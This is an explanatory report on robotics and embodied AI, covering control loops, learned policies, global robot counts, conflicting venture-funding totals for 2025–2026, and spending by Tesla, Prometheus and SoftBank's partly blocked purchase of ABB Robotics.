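# Investment in robotics and AI's growing control over physical systems

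## What robots, embodied AI and industrial control are

A robot is a machine that moves itself or other things under its own control system, with some independence from a human operator. Most industrial robots are mechanical arms, and most of those repeat motions that an engineer programmed. In the past few years, developers have started to run robots with large AI models related to those behind chatbots. Some operators of factories, laboratories and infrastructure have also started using AI to help control their equipment. Investors, companies and governments are spending heavily on both. The results matter for costs, wages and economic growth, and for safety, because a software error in a heavy machine can injure someone.

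Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot or vehicle. Investors and vendors more often use the term "physical AI", which refers more loosely to AI applied to physical things and which data providers define differently.

Engineers use the word "robot" more strictly than journalists do. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means only the ability to do an intended task from current sensor readings without human intervention. A thermostat is not a robot under this definition because it moves nothing. Nor is an arm that a person steers from a distance, which ISO calls a "robotic device". Robot companies nonetheless commonly use such remote control, or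 teleoperation, to do work, rescue stuck machines and record training data.

### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

One example is a robot arm that picks metal brackets out of a bin and lays them on a conveyor. The brackets lie in a heap, so no two picks are alike. A camera above the bin records an image with depth. Software finds a bracket with nothing on top of it, works out its position and tilt, and selects two faces for the gripper to close on. A planner then computes a path that avoids the walls of the bin and turns it into a series of angles for each joint. Motors move the joints, the gripper closes, and a sensor measures the gap between its fingers. If the gap is zero, the gripper is empty and the cycle starts again with a new image.

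The motors and the gripper are actuators, the parts that turn a command into motion or force. In other machines the actuator may be a valve, a pump or a circuit breaker.

This example has two control loops, one inside the other. The outer loop runs once per pick and takes a few seconds. The inner loop runs in every joint, often hundreds of times a second or faster. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and the controller compares it with the planned angle and slightly adjusts the current to the motor. Both loops are closed-loop control, which means the controller measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next, with no human step between. A toaster, by contrast, is open-loop because it heats for a set time whatever the colour of the bread.

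### Control of plant and infrastructure

Most computer-controlled equipment looks nothing like a robot. In its 2023 security guide, NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term operational technology (OT) to mean programmable systems that monitor or control physical devices and processes. These include the controls of a refinery, a railway, a power grid or an office block's ventilation.

Industrial control uses the same loop as a robot arm. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint), and an actuator pushes the process towards that target. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to fixed logic. In a water network, a PLC at each pumping station can run the local pumps while a distant control room gathers readings and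 sends commands.

Human operators supervise these loops from a display, adjusting setpoints and alarms and stepping in when something goes wrong. They seldom work the valves themselves, partly because some processes need faster and steadier corrections than a person can make. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. It also describes layered control loops, in which the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of another, so a change at the top passes down without anyone adjusting the lower loops directly. Any person or software with permission to change setpoints therefore has a good deal of control over the plant.

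### Fixed programs, feedback and learned policies

The simplest controller is a fixed program. An arm that welds car bodies can go to the same points in the same order each time, because a clamp holds each body in the same place. The motion is fast and repeatable, and an engineer can read every line of the program and test it before the arm moves. But if a panel arrives two centimetres out of place, the arm welds the wrong spot. A program can include branches (if the tank is full, stop the pump), and PLC logic consists largely of these. Even with branches, a program covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down.

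Classical feedback control copes with disturbances that nobody listed. Its standard form, the PID controller, computes a command $u$ from the error $e$, the setpoint minus the measurement:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Suppose the setpoint of a heated tank is 70 °C, and the first term alone opens the steam valve by 5% for each degree of error. At 64 °C the valve is 30% open. The valve closes as the tank warms, but the tank also loses heat. If it loses as much heat as a 10% opening supplies, the temperature settles at 68 °C, where the two-degree error keeps the valve 10% open. The second term corrects this shortfall by adding up the error over time, so that even a small error eventually opens the valve further. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. All three terms depend only on the error, so the controller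 responds in the same way whether the tank was cooled by an open window or a delivery of cold water.

Feedback control needs a quantity that a sensor can measure and a target for it. Many everyday jobs have neither. For example, "untangle these cables" and "find a bracket that is free to lift" cannot be reduced to a temperature or an angle.

For jobs like these, engineers use a learned policy, a function (usually a neural network) that maps sensor readings to actions and is trained rather than written by hand. Training adjusts the function's numbers until its output matches recorded demonstrations, or until it earns a high score by trial and error, often in simulation. A good policy can pick up a bracket lying at an angle that was not in its training data. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that control from an explicit mathematical model is efficient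 in structured, predictable settings but needs reprogramming when they change, while learning adapts to messy settings but requires heavy computation and large datasets. Learned policies are also harder to verify, which is probably the larger drawback for safety. An engineer can often prove that a simple feedback loop will stay stable within known limits, but there is usually no such proof for a large network, and tests cover only the situations that the testers tried.

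A single robot can combine these approaches. In the bin-picking arm, a learned network may choose the grasp while feedback loops drive the joints, a fixed sequence orders the steps, and fixed logic cuts the power if someone opens the gate. A company that describes a robot as "AI-controlled" may mean that AI does only some of these jobs.

Until recently, most learned policies did one task each, and a new object or instruction required new data. After 2022, large language and vision models gave robots broad knowledge that engineers didn't have to supply, such as what a mug looks like from behind, that it has a handle, and what "put it by the sink" means. These are foundation models, large networks that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to a review by Psiris and colleagues, between 2018 and 2021 researchers mostly used ready-made language and image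 models to help robots with perception, while hand-built controllers still determined the motion. Web text and pictures contain no robot actions, so from 2022 researchers added large collections of recorded robot movement and trained single models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. The success of chatbots also suggested that more data and bigger networks might produce one model for many robots and many jobs. It is unclear whether this approach will work for robots, since nobody has as much data on robot movement as the web has text, and the same review lists slow responses and unforeseen failures among the unsolved problems.

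### Kinds of robot

An industrial arm usually stands in one place, and engineers arrange the surroundings to suit it. ISO's definition of an industrial robot requires a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator with at least three programmable axes, or independent directions of movement. Many arms have six. The gripper or welding gun at the end is formally a separate part.

Mobile warehouse robots carry shelves, boxes or pallets across a floor that the operator has mapped and largely controls. Their main difficulty is traffic, and many of them never grasp anything. Autonomous vehicles travel on public roads, at much higher speed and among people who have no training in how to behave around them. In one respect a car has an easier task than a robot arm, because it has to avoid contact, while an arm must constantly handle things that slip, bend and break. Drones also have to avoid contact. Classical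 feedback control keeps them level, and many still fly under a remote pilot or along a preset route.

A humanoid robot has roughly human arms and upper body, on legs or wheels. The argument for this shape is that stairs, shelves and tools already fit human bodies, so one machine could move between jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace. But a humanoid with legs and hands combines the problems of the other types and must also keep its balance. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and often dependent on teleoperation. Under ISO's definition, a humanoid that a person steers throughout is arguably not a robot.

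These machines also differ in what happens when they stop. An arm with brakes can freeze in place and a warehouse robot can halt in an aisle, but a car that halts in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A drone without power falls, and a legged humanoid falls over, possibly onto someone.

### How many robots there are

IFR collects data from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots, directly or through national associations, and uses it to estimate how many robots are still in use. Its latest estimate, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), is 5 million at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. The table gives IFR's figures for new robots in 2025.

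| Kind of robot | New units in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots, world | over 600,000 | +11% |
| Industrial robots, China only | 354,000 | +20% |
| Professional service robots, all | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Transport and logistics robots only | 117,500 | +21% |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | +57% |
| Full-size humanoids (over 140 cm) | about 7,000 | not stated |
| Consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | +37% |

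China installed 59% of the year's new industrial robots, roughly nine for every one installed in the United States. The United States came second with almost 38,500 and Japan third with about 36,200. China's share of the robots already in use is smaller because other countries started earlier. IFR (2025) put that share at 43.5% in 2024, compared with 9.7% for Japan and 8.4% for the United States. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of their home market in 2025.

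Even 5 million robots are few compared with the number of manufacturing workers. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66 employees. South Korea has the highest density, at 1,066 per 10,000.

IFR (2026) uses the ISO definition of "industrial robot", so the 5 million robots in its census are programmable manipulators. Warehouse robots that only carry boxes count as service robots, and the industrial count excludes self-driving cars and drones. The consumer total is far larger than everything else and consists mainly of household machines such as robot vacuum cleaners.

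Humanoids are few compared with ordinary industrial robots. Factories installed about 85 industrial robots in 2025 for every full-size humanoid sold anywhere. That ratio is rough, because the service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry, and IFR strongly discourages comparisons between its reports. But even if the sample missed half of all humanoids, the ratio would be above 40 to one. The numbers are rising quickly. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites a count by the market researcher Counterpoint of more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026, including small models for shows, teaching and research. IFR forecasts 655,000 new industrial robots for all of 2026, rising to 806,000 in 2029.

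### Investment terms

Many of the companies building the newer kinds of robot are start-ups, and three terms recur in news of their finances. Venture capital is money that specialist funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few large successes will make up for many failures. A funding round is a sale of new shares by a company, usually to several investors on agreed terms. Post-money valuation is the value of the whole company, including the new money, implied by the price of those shares. If investors pay $100 million for a tenth of a company, its post-money valuation is $1 billion, but only the $100 million is cash the company can spend. A headline about a "billion-dollar" robot maker may refer to either the money raised or the valuation.

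## How much venture capital robotics receives and why the totals differ

Robotics start-ups raised a record amount of venture capital in 2025 and have raised much more than that in 2026. Totals for 2025 range from about $20 billion to about $41 billion because the firms that compile them differ on what counts as robotics, especially on military drones and self-driving cars, and because one of the best-known counts leaves out China.

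### The main totals for 2025

PitchBook, which sells data on private investment, publishes one of the more detailed counts. Its *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) reports $27.7 billion in 1,009 deals worldwide, up from $13.7 billion in 851 deals in 2024. The total includes military drones, robot parts and the software that runs robots. It also includes companies that operate automated factories, such as Hadrian, which raised $391 million late in the year to expand its production of aerospace and defence parts. None of PitchBook's eight segments covers self-driving cars.

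The venture firm F-Prime starts from PitchBook's data but arrives at a total a quarter lower, $20.4 billion for 2025 (*State of Robotics 2026*, 2026). It includes defence and self-driving cars and trucks, but covers only companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel.

Andra Keay, who writes a newsletter on robotics start-ups, adds up funding rounds month by month. In *Robotics Funding Rounds by Month*, Keay (2026) puts the 2025 total at roughly $35 billion and lists 127 rounds in December. The lists include humanoids, construction machines and laboratory robots for biotechnology, as well as defence companies and at least some developers of self-driving cars, such as Britain's Wayve.

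The largest figure, $40.7 billion, comes from *AI gets physical* (2026), a newsletter from CB Insights, another market-data company, though it has also appeared in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the engineers' society IEEE. (IEEE's robotics society has a separate funding report, which Shehadi, Keay and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Insights from the 2025 Global Robotics Industry Funding Report*.) CB Insights' *The state of AI report* lists defence companies (Helsing, Anduril and Saronic) and autonomous-driving companies (Applied Intuition and Neolix) among the year's top robotics rounds, alongside humanoid makers. CB Insights therefore counts both of the disputed categories, and it covers the whole world, which probably explains much of the gap. A summary of its research, *The physical AI models market map*, reports a 74% increase over 2024.

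| Count | 2025 total | Change on 2024 | Defence and drones | Self-driving cars | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Prime | $20.4 billion | +3% | yes | yes | no |
| Javaheri for PitchBook | $27.7 billion | +102% | yes | no segment | yes |
| Keay | about $35 billion | not stated | yes | yes | yes |
| CB Insights | $40.7 billion | +74% | yes | yes | yes |

The growth rates differ even more than the totals. Robotics funding doubled in a year by PitchBook's count but barely grew by F-Prime's. Most of that difference comes from self-driving cars, especially Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in 2024, which helped lift F-Prime's self-driving category to $8.4 billion. In 2025 the category fell to roughly $1 billion, as companies spent money they already had. Without self-driving vehicles, F-Prime's total rose 70%, from about $11.5 billion to about $19.5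 billion. The small growth in its headline figure therefore mostly reflects the timing of Waymo's fundraising.

Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. OODA Loop's *Robotics Startup Funding Rises* (2025) reports just over $6 billion under the "robotics" label in Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, for roughly the first seven months of 2025. PitchBook counted $15.9 billion in the first six months. New Market Pitch's *Robotics Startup Funding 2025-2026*, a market-research vendor's report, is stricter still. It counts only companies whose business is almost entirely professional robots, and its total is $4.58 billion across 37 deals in the year to June 2026. That looks too low even for so narrow a definition, because PitchBook recorded 63 deals for industrial robots alone in the last quarter of 2025. The vendor probably missed some rounds as well as excluding others.

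### Segments, countries and deal sizes

Defence was PitchBook's largest segment in 2025 at $8 billion, of which drones accounted for $6.2 billion. The table shows how Javaheri divides the year's money. The averages are value divided by number of deals.

| Segment | Raised in 2025 | Deals | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and security | $8.0 billion | 234 | $34 million |
| Industrial | $5.9 billion | 201 | $29 million |
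| Consumer | $5.3 billion | 94 | $56 million |
| Software and AI | $3.4 billion | 124 | $27 million |
| Medical and healthcare | $1.9 billion | 83 | $23 million |
| Hardware and components | $1.5 billion | 134 | $11 million |
| Logistics and warehousing | $1.2 billion | 81 | $15 million |

Agriculture and food make up the remainder, about half a billion dollars. Investment in defence grew by 139% in a year, while investment in logistics fell by 28.5%. Logistics includes mobile warehouse robots, which are already used in large numbers.

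PitchBook sorts companies by use, so humanoids have no row of their own. It files the Chinese humanoid makers Galbot and Robotera under industrial robots and consumer robots, respectively. It lists Generative Bionics, an Italian humanoid developer, under uncrewed aircraft, which must be a mistake. F-Prime groups humanoids with companies that build robot foundation models (large models meant to control many kinds of robot). Investment in this group rose from $0.3 billion in 2023 to $2 billion in 2024 and $6.1 billion in 2025. It was the fastest-growing part of F-Prime's count, although defence was still slightly larger at $6.3 billion.

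F-Prime counted $16.3 billion of investment in the Americas in 2025, $3.9 billion in Europe and $0.2 billion in Israel. Including China would lower the Americas' 80% share, though it is hard to say by how much. The omission matters more in 2026. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) cites the Chinese data provider ITJuzi, which counted 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) for embodied AI in the first half of 2026, in 322 deals. That is five times the total of about $3 billion a year earlier, and two-thirds of what F-Prime counted across all its regions in the whole of 2025. Yicai attributes the jump to progress in language models, government support and investors' hopes that leading developers will soon list on the stock market.

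A few large deals account for most of the money. In F-Prime's data for 2025, 29 rounds of more than $150 million raised $13.5 billion, two-thirds of the total. Another 48 rounds of between $50 million and $150 million raised $4.1 billion. F-Prime attributes all the growth of the past two years to rounds above $50 million, and finds that smaller rounds, the kind young robot companies typically raise, have been flat for five years.

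Funding for construction robots shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to Crunchbase data cited in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* (November 2026), the sector raised about $1.6 billion in 2026 up to 29 October, compared with $389 million in all of 2025. The number of rounds rose from 28 to 30. Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machinery, raised $870 million of the 2026 total in two rounds.

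### The first half of 2026 without its largest rounds

Crunchbase counted $47.4 billion for physical AI worldwide in the first half of 2026. That is more than any of the totals for the whole of 2025, but two rounds supplied 44% of it. Waymo raised $16 billion in February, at a post-money valuation of $126 billion according to ION Analytics' *Physical AI draws record capital as investors look beyond software* (2026). Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons, raised $5 billion in the second quarter, as KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) records. Subtracting both leaves

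$$47.4 - 16 - 5 = 26.4 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

A third very large round could change the result. Prometheus, an American company that develops AI for engineering and manufacturing, raised $12 billion in June. If Crunchbase filed it under physical AI, removing it as well would leave only $14.4 billion. Crunchbase probably didn't, since SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026), which reports Crunchbase's figures, lists Prometheus among the "frontier labs", next to developers of language models such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a database can give one company several labels, so Crunchbase may have filed Prometheus under both.

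Regional counts also suggest that $14.4 billion would be too low. ION Analytics found $24.2 billion of physical AI deals in North America in the first quarter, or $8.2 billion without Waymo. Adding ITJuzi's $13.8 billion for China to the $8.2 billion gives $22 billion, before counting any European deals or North America's second quarter. This sum is rough, because ION Analytics includes acquisitions and ITJuzi defines the field differently, but it is still much more consistent with $26.4 billion than with $14.4 billion.

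Comparing this with the first half of 2025 requires the same adjustment to the earlier figure. Crunchbase published no matching physical AI total for that period, so the nearest substitute is PitchBook's $15.9 billion. Waymo raised nothing in those months, but Anduril raised $2.5 billion in the second quarter, according to freewritings.law's *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025). Subtracting that leaves $13.4 billion.

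| | First half of 2025 (PitchBook) | First half of 2026 (Crunchbase) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | $15.9 billion | $47.4 billion | 3.0 |
| Without Waymo and Anduril | $13.4 billion | $26.4 billion | 2.0 |

Excluding the largest rounds, venture funding came closer to doubling than tripling. Some of that growth may come from the change of data provider, since Crunchbase's physical AI category is probably wider than PitchBook's robotics category. PitchBook's data for the second quarter of 2025 also included several other large financings, so excluding more rounds would lower the 2025 figure too.

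Comparisons within a single provider's data avoid the first problem and also show strong growth. Funding under Crunchbase's robotics label rose from $4.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Institutional Investor reports. Keay counted $4.3 billion in January 2026, five times as much as in January 2025, and ITJuzi's figure for China also rose fivefold. A doubling therefore looks like a cautious estimate of growth across the whole field.

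Investment in physical AI, including Waymo and Anduril, averaged almost $24 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. The $9.9 billion for the third quarter covers only what Crunchbase labels robotics, so the lower figure does not mean that investment collapsed after June.

Investment in humanoids has also grown quickly. Dealroom, a European data company, counted $8.7 billion in 2026 up to 22 July. That is already more than the $6.1 billion F-Prime counted for humanoids and robot models together in all of 2025, although F-Prime leaves out the many Chinese makers.

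European robotics funding can jump sharply in a single quarter. Tech.eu's *Robotics funding rises to €2.8B from €186M prior period* (2026) counted €2.77 billion in the 90 days to 18 August, almost 15 times as much as in the period before, while the number of deals rose only from 13 to 17. Tech.eu warns that the low starting point inflates the multiple. According to a headline in PitchBook's *Robotics* news listing, European robotics and drone companies had more than doubled their 2025 total by mid-October, which is a steadier measure than one quarter's growth.

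Keay left Waymo's $16 billion out of February's robotics funding total, which came to $4.4 billion in 113 rounds without it, and complained that Waymo "completely ruins the monthly robotics funding stats". Leaving Waymo out is sensible when judging how easily an ordinary robot company can raise money. But Waymo's cars are robots in the everyday sense and carry passengers on public roads, so a total of the capital going into machines that AI controls should include it.

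A funding round like Anduril's can also appear in two sectors' totals. KPMG lists Anduril's $5 billion under defence technology, along with $1.7 billion for Saronic, which builds autonomous ships, and $1.5 billion for the drone company Shield AI. PitchBook's separate count for defence technology reached $19.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Keay. Adding that to a robotics total would count many drone makers twice.

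### Robotics beside the rest of venture capital

Robotics remains a small share of a venture market dominated by a few AI developers. According to SiliconANGLE, Crunchbase counted $510 billion of total venture investment in the first half of 2026, already more than the $440 billion in all of 2025. Physical AI's $47.4 billion is 9% of the first-half total, or about 5% without Waymo and Anduril.

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main products are language models, together raised $217 billion in the same six months. That was 43% of all venture money and 4.6 times the total for physical AI. Anthropic's $65 billion in the second quarter exceeded the physical AI total for both quarters.

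Those two companies also distort the percentages. Without their $217 billion, physical AI's share of the market is 16%. Estimates of the overall market also differ. KPMG (2026) puts global venture investment for the half-year at $560.3 billion, a tenth more than Crunchbase's figure.

According to PitchBook, robotics received 3.5% of global venture money in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. Its share of deals rose only from 2.0% to 2.5%, so the average robotics deal in 2025 was more than twice the size of the average venture deal. A drone maker or a humanoid robot company has to pay for a production line long before it has much revenue. Companies outside robotics also raise very large rounds. Axios (2026) reports that deals of $100 million or more made up over 81% of the venture money American companies raised in the first half of 2026.

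### Why an announced round can exceed the cash received

Almost all of these totals are based on amounts that companies and investors announce, which can include money not yet paid. In June 2026 Neura Robotics, a German maker of humanoids and other robots, announced a funding round of "up to $1.4 billion" at a valuation of $7 billion. The stablecoin issuer Tether led the round, and Nvidia, Amazon, Bosch and the European Investment Bank took part. According to Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026), Neura will receive the full amount only if it meets performance milestones.

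Investors use such terms to limit their risk. They agree on a price and a maximum, pay part of the money at the start, and release the rest in instalments as the company reaches agreed targets, such as a number of robots delivered or a level of sales. Suppose, for illustration, that Neura received a third of its money at signing. It would then have about $470 million, while a database that recorded the headline figure would show $1.4 billion. If Neura missed every later target, it would never receive the other $930 million, and the database might never be corrected.

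Neura's whole $1.4 billion round equals only 3% of Crunchbase's broad total of $47.4 billion, so the possible error there is small. The possible error is proportionally larger in narrower categories, since the round equals 16% of Dealroom's figure for humanoids and would make up more than a third of the European surge that Tech.eu recorded.

Other counting conventions can inflate the totals. Apptronik, an American maker of humanoid robots, raised $520 million in February 2026 as an extension of an earlier round. Anyone who recorded the whole enlarged round as new would count the earlier money twice. ION Analytics combines funding with acquisitions, but the price of an acquisition usually goes to the acquired company's shareholders rather than into building robots.

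Other errors make the totals too low. Keay found no published amount for about a third of the rounds in January 2026, and these count as zero. Keay expects most of them to be small, so together they probably do not offset the overcount from even one round of Neura's size that pays out only in part.

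## What companies and governments spend on robotics and what they buy

Venture totals leave out most of what large companies and governments spend on robots. Tesla pays for its humanoid robot, Optimus, out of its own cash. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank has agreed to buy an established robot maker, and Chinese cities run their own robot funds. These sums are hard to add up because few of them are for robots alone and many of the best-known figures are for planned spending.

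The table separates money that buyers have already paid, money that depends on a signed agreement, and nonbinding targets and forecasts.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's capital spending, January to September 2026 | $13.0 billion | spent, on all products |
| Tesla's capital spending, rest of 2026 | about $7 billion | forecast |
| Prometheus's two funding rounds | $18.2 billion | raised; amount spent unknown |
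| Holding company linked to Prometheus | up to $100 billion | reported plan |
| SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics | $5.375 billion | agreed, not completed; Chinese part prohibited |
| China's national venture guidance fund | about 1 trillion yuan | target over 20 years, for many technologies |
| EU partnership on AI, data and robotics | up to €1.3 billion | planned for 2021–2030 |

### Tesla's Fremont factory

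At the start of 2026, Tesla planned more than $20 billion of capital expenditure (spending on buildings, machines and other long-lasting equipment), over twice its 2025 level. MarketBeat (2026), a stock-market site, lists six new factories in the plan, only one of which makes robots. The others are for robotaxis, lorries, battery cells, grid batteries and refining. The plan also included computing for AI.

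Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars at Fremont, California, removed their production lines and began installing lines for its Optimus robot in the same space. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) also describes construction of a second Optimus factory in Texas as "in full swing". Optimus production at Fremont started in the third quarter.

According to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Tesla designed its first Optimus line in Fremont to make a million robots a year and eventually wants its Texas plant to make ten million. A million a year is about 140 times the number of full-size humanoids that IFR counted as sold worldwide in 2025. But Tesla has published no output, order or revenue figures for Optimus, and it left the robot's capacity blank in its October results. Chief executive Elon Musk told investors that the target of 20,000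 robots a week, or about a million a year, was at least another year away.

Tesla will keep the first robots for itself. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them for its Optimus Academy, where they will practise tasks and record the results as training data. Even 10,000 would exceed IFR's count for 2025. Tesla needs these practice robots because recordings of robots at work are scarce. It also collects data by having robots watch its factory workers, paying people to demonstrate tasks, and using internet videos of people using their hands. Musk now expects deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) attributes the delay to the hands, durability and AI.

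So at first this money goes more toward a way to train robots than toward robots for sale. If the training works, Tesla can copy the software into every later robot, and each new one will cost only its hardware. Otherwise, Tesla will own a large factory for robots that few customers can use.

Tesla has changed its forecast for 2026 capital spending twice. *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the forecast rose from about $20 billion in January to more than $25 billion in April, stayed there in July, and fell to "in excess of $20 billion" in October. Tesla had spent $13.01 billion by the end of September, so it would need to spend about $7 billion more in the last quarter to reach $20 billion. Reaching $25 billion would have required about $12 billion, more than double what it spent in any earlier quarter of the year.

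Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026). Musk is exploring a merger of Tesla with SpaceX, the rocket company he also runs, and lower spending leaves Tesla with more cash beforehand. Tesla paid $4.73 billion in the third quarter, less than the $7.5 billion analysts had expected, partly because of timing. At the end of September it owed $3.67 billion for equipment and construction that it had recorded but not yet paid for, $1.04 billion more than in June. Adding that increase to the third-quarter payments gives about $5.8 billion, still well below what analysts had expected.

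Tesla does not publish a robot budget, so there is no evidence either way on whether the cut reduced spending on Optimus. Production of Optimus began in 2026, as Tesla had planned, and the new forecast only returns to January's level.

Even with full access to Tesla's accounts, it would be hard to work out how much the company spends on robots. Its humanoid robot, Optimus, took over an existing building in Fremont, so the cost of converting it understates the value of what the robot business uses. Cortex 2, a Tesla computing cluster in Texas with more than 115 megawatts of capacity, trains software for both cars and humanoids, and any division of its cost between them would be somewhat arbitrary. Engineers' wages mostly count as research and development, which is outside the capital budget. According to 易, Tesla's research spending was $2.76 billion in the third quarter, up about 69% from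 a year earlier.

CFO Dive (2026), a news site for finance executives, quotes Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, listing what the rising capital budget would pay for: robotaxis, Optimus capacity, a semiconductor plant, solar manufacturing, AI computing and ordinary car production. Taneja gave no amounts. If, for illustration, Optimus received a tenth of the $20 billion, that would be $2 billion, or a third of what F-Prime counted for all humanoid and robot-model start-ups in 2025. One company's internal budget could therefore noticeably change estimates of how much money goes into humanoids, but counting the whole $20 billion would overstate the total because the budget also covers Tesla's other projects.

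### Prometheus and the plan to buy industrial firms

Prometheus also aims to change how factories make things, but it starts with engineering rather than robots. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, leads it with Vik Bajaj, a former Google executive. It launched in November 2025 with $6.2 billion in funding, and Bezos was the largest backer. In June 2026, when it had about 150 employees, it raised another $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock.

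Prometheus is building what its founders call an "artificial general engineer". In Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion*, Bezos gives the example of a customer who wants an existing jet engine with 10% more thrust, a change that can take ten years. Engineers have to redesign parts, build and test prototypes, and work out how to mass-produce them, and a failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one. The company wants to make this process at least ten times faster.

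Axios reports that Prometheus is not about robotics or automating factories, although Bezos accepts that customers could use it to design robots and automated factories. This is a good reason to leave Prometheus's $12 billion out of a robotics total, even though many investors would call it physical AI. An AI system that helps design a turbine blade does not move anything, but it can still influence many factory machines, because the design determines what they cut, weld and assemble.

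Prometheus also lacks training data. Bezos and Bajaj acknowledge that manufacturing has no equivalent of the internet to train on. Industrial companies hold the records that would help, such as failed tests, machine settings and the changes that fixed a bad batch, and they have little reason to give them to an outsider.

Buying those companies would be one way to get the records. Axios mentions a reported effort to raise $100 billion for an affiliated holding company, which would buy older industrial firms and feed their data into Prometheus. The founders declined to discuss it. The Next Web's *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12 billion at $41 billion valuation* (2026) puts the amount sought at "tens of billions" and describes the targets as firms that would benefit from the technology. Neither outlet names a firm the holding company has bought or an investor that has committed money to it, so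 the $100 billion is a reported goal and should not be counted in investment totals.

If the plan went ahead, it would matter more for control of machines than the $12 billion does. An owner can tell factory managers to share data and connect new software to their equipment, while a software supplier has to persuade each factory. The owner also decides who may change setpoints, how much testing is needed before a change and whether a person must approve it. At the price SoftBank agreed to pay for ABB Robotics, $100 billion would buy about 18 businesses, so one group could make these decisions for many plants.

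Owning the firms would not make the software work, though. A factory that makes aircraft parts would still have to satisfy safety regulators whenever it changed a process, and an AI model trained on one plant's records may not help much in a plant with different machines. The reported plan looks strongest as a way to obtain data and a first group of customers, but it may not be a cheap one, since most of the money would go to the firms' existing shareholders.

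### SoftBank, ABB and the Chinese prohibition

SoftBank's purchase of ABB Robotics is further along than the Prometheus plan, but it is not complete. ABB is a Swiss-Swedish engineering group and one of the world's largest makers of industrial robots, with more than 7,000 employees in its robotics division. In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy the division for $5.375 billion, subject to the usual adjustments. ABB describes that figure as enterprise value, the price before adjusting for the division's cash and debts.

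SoftBank wants to combine ABB's robots with its other robotics investments and with AI. "SoftBank's next frontier is Physical AI," said its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, when the companies announced the deal. ABB already has the machines and trusting customers that a start-up with a promising AI model for robots would have to find, along with factories, service engineers and the control software for its arms. The purchase would give SoftBank a say over which AI ABB offers in future products, but not control of the robots that ABB's customers already own.

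The deal needed approval in China, the United States and the European Union, and SoftBank expected to complete it in mid-to-late 2026. In June it was still waiting for regulators, but Kinghorst (2026) used the headline *Japanese SoftBank acquires robotics arm of ABB to create super AI*.

On 4 November, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks notified SoftBank that it was prohibited from acquiring ABB's robotics business in China, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). ABB confirmed the decision the next day. As the companies describe it, the order does not cover ABB's robotics operations in other countries.

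The headline of Europa Press' *China bloquea la compra por 4.782 millones de la división de robótica* (2026) describes China as blocking the purchase of the whole division, but the article's first sentence limits the prohibition to the business in China and calls it an obstacle to the rest of the purchase. The *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities planned to block the full sale, according to EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). Neither ABB nor SoftBank has confirmed that plan.

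The global deal is therefore still pending. By 10 November the companies were considering whether to separate the Chinese operations and sell the rest to SoftBank, according to EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026). They had not announced a new price or timetable, and ABB said the deal still needed regulatory clearances.

A separation would be expensive for SoftBank, because China is the division's largest national market. ABB also has a robot factory in Shanghai. If ABB kept the Chinese business, the two owners would have to agree on who could use the brand, the designs and the control software, and on whether the Shanghai factory could keep supplying customers outside China. They would presumably also have to negotiate a lower price.

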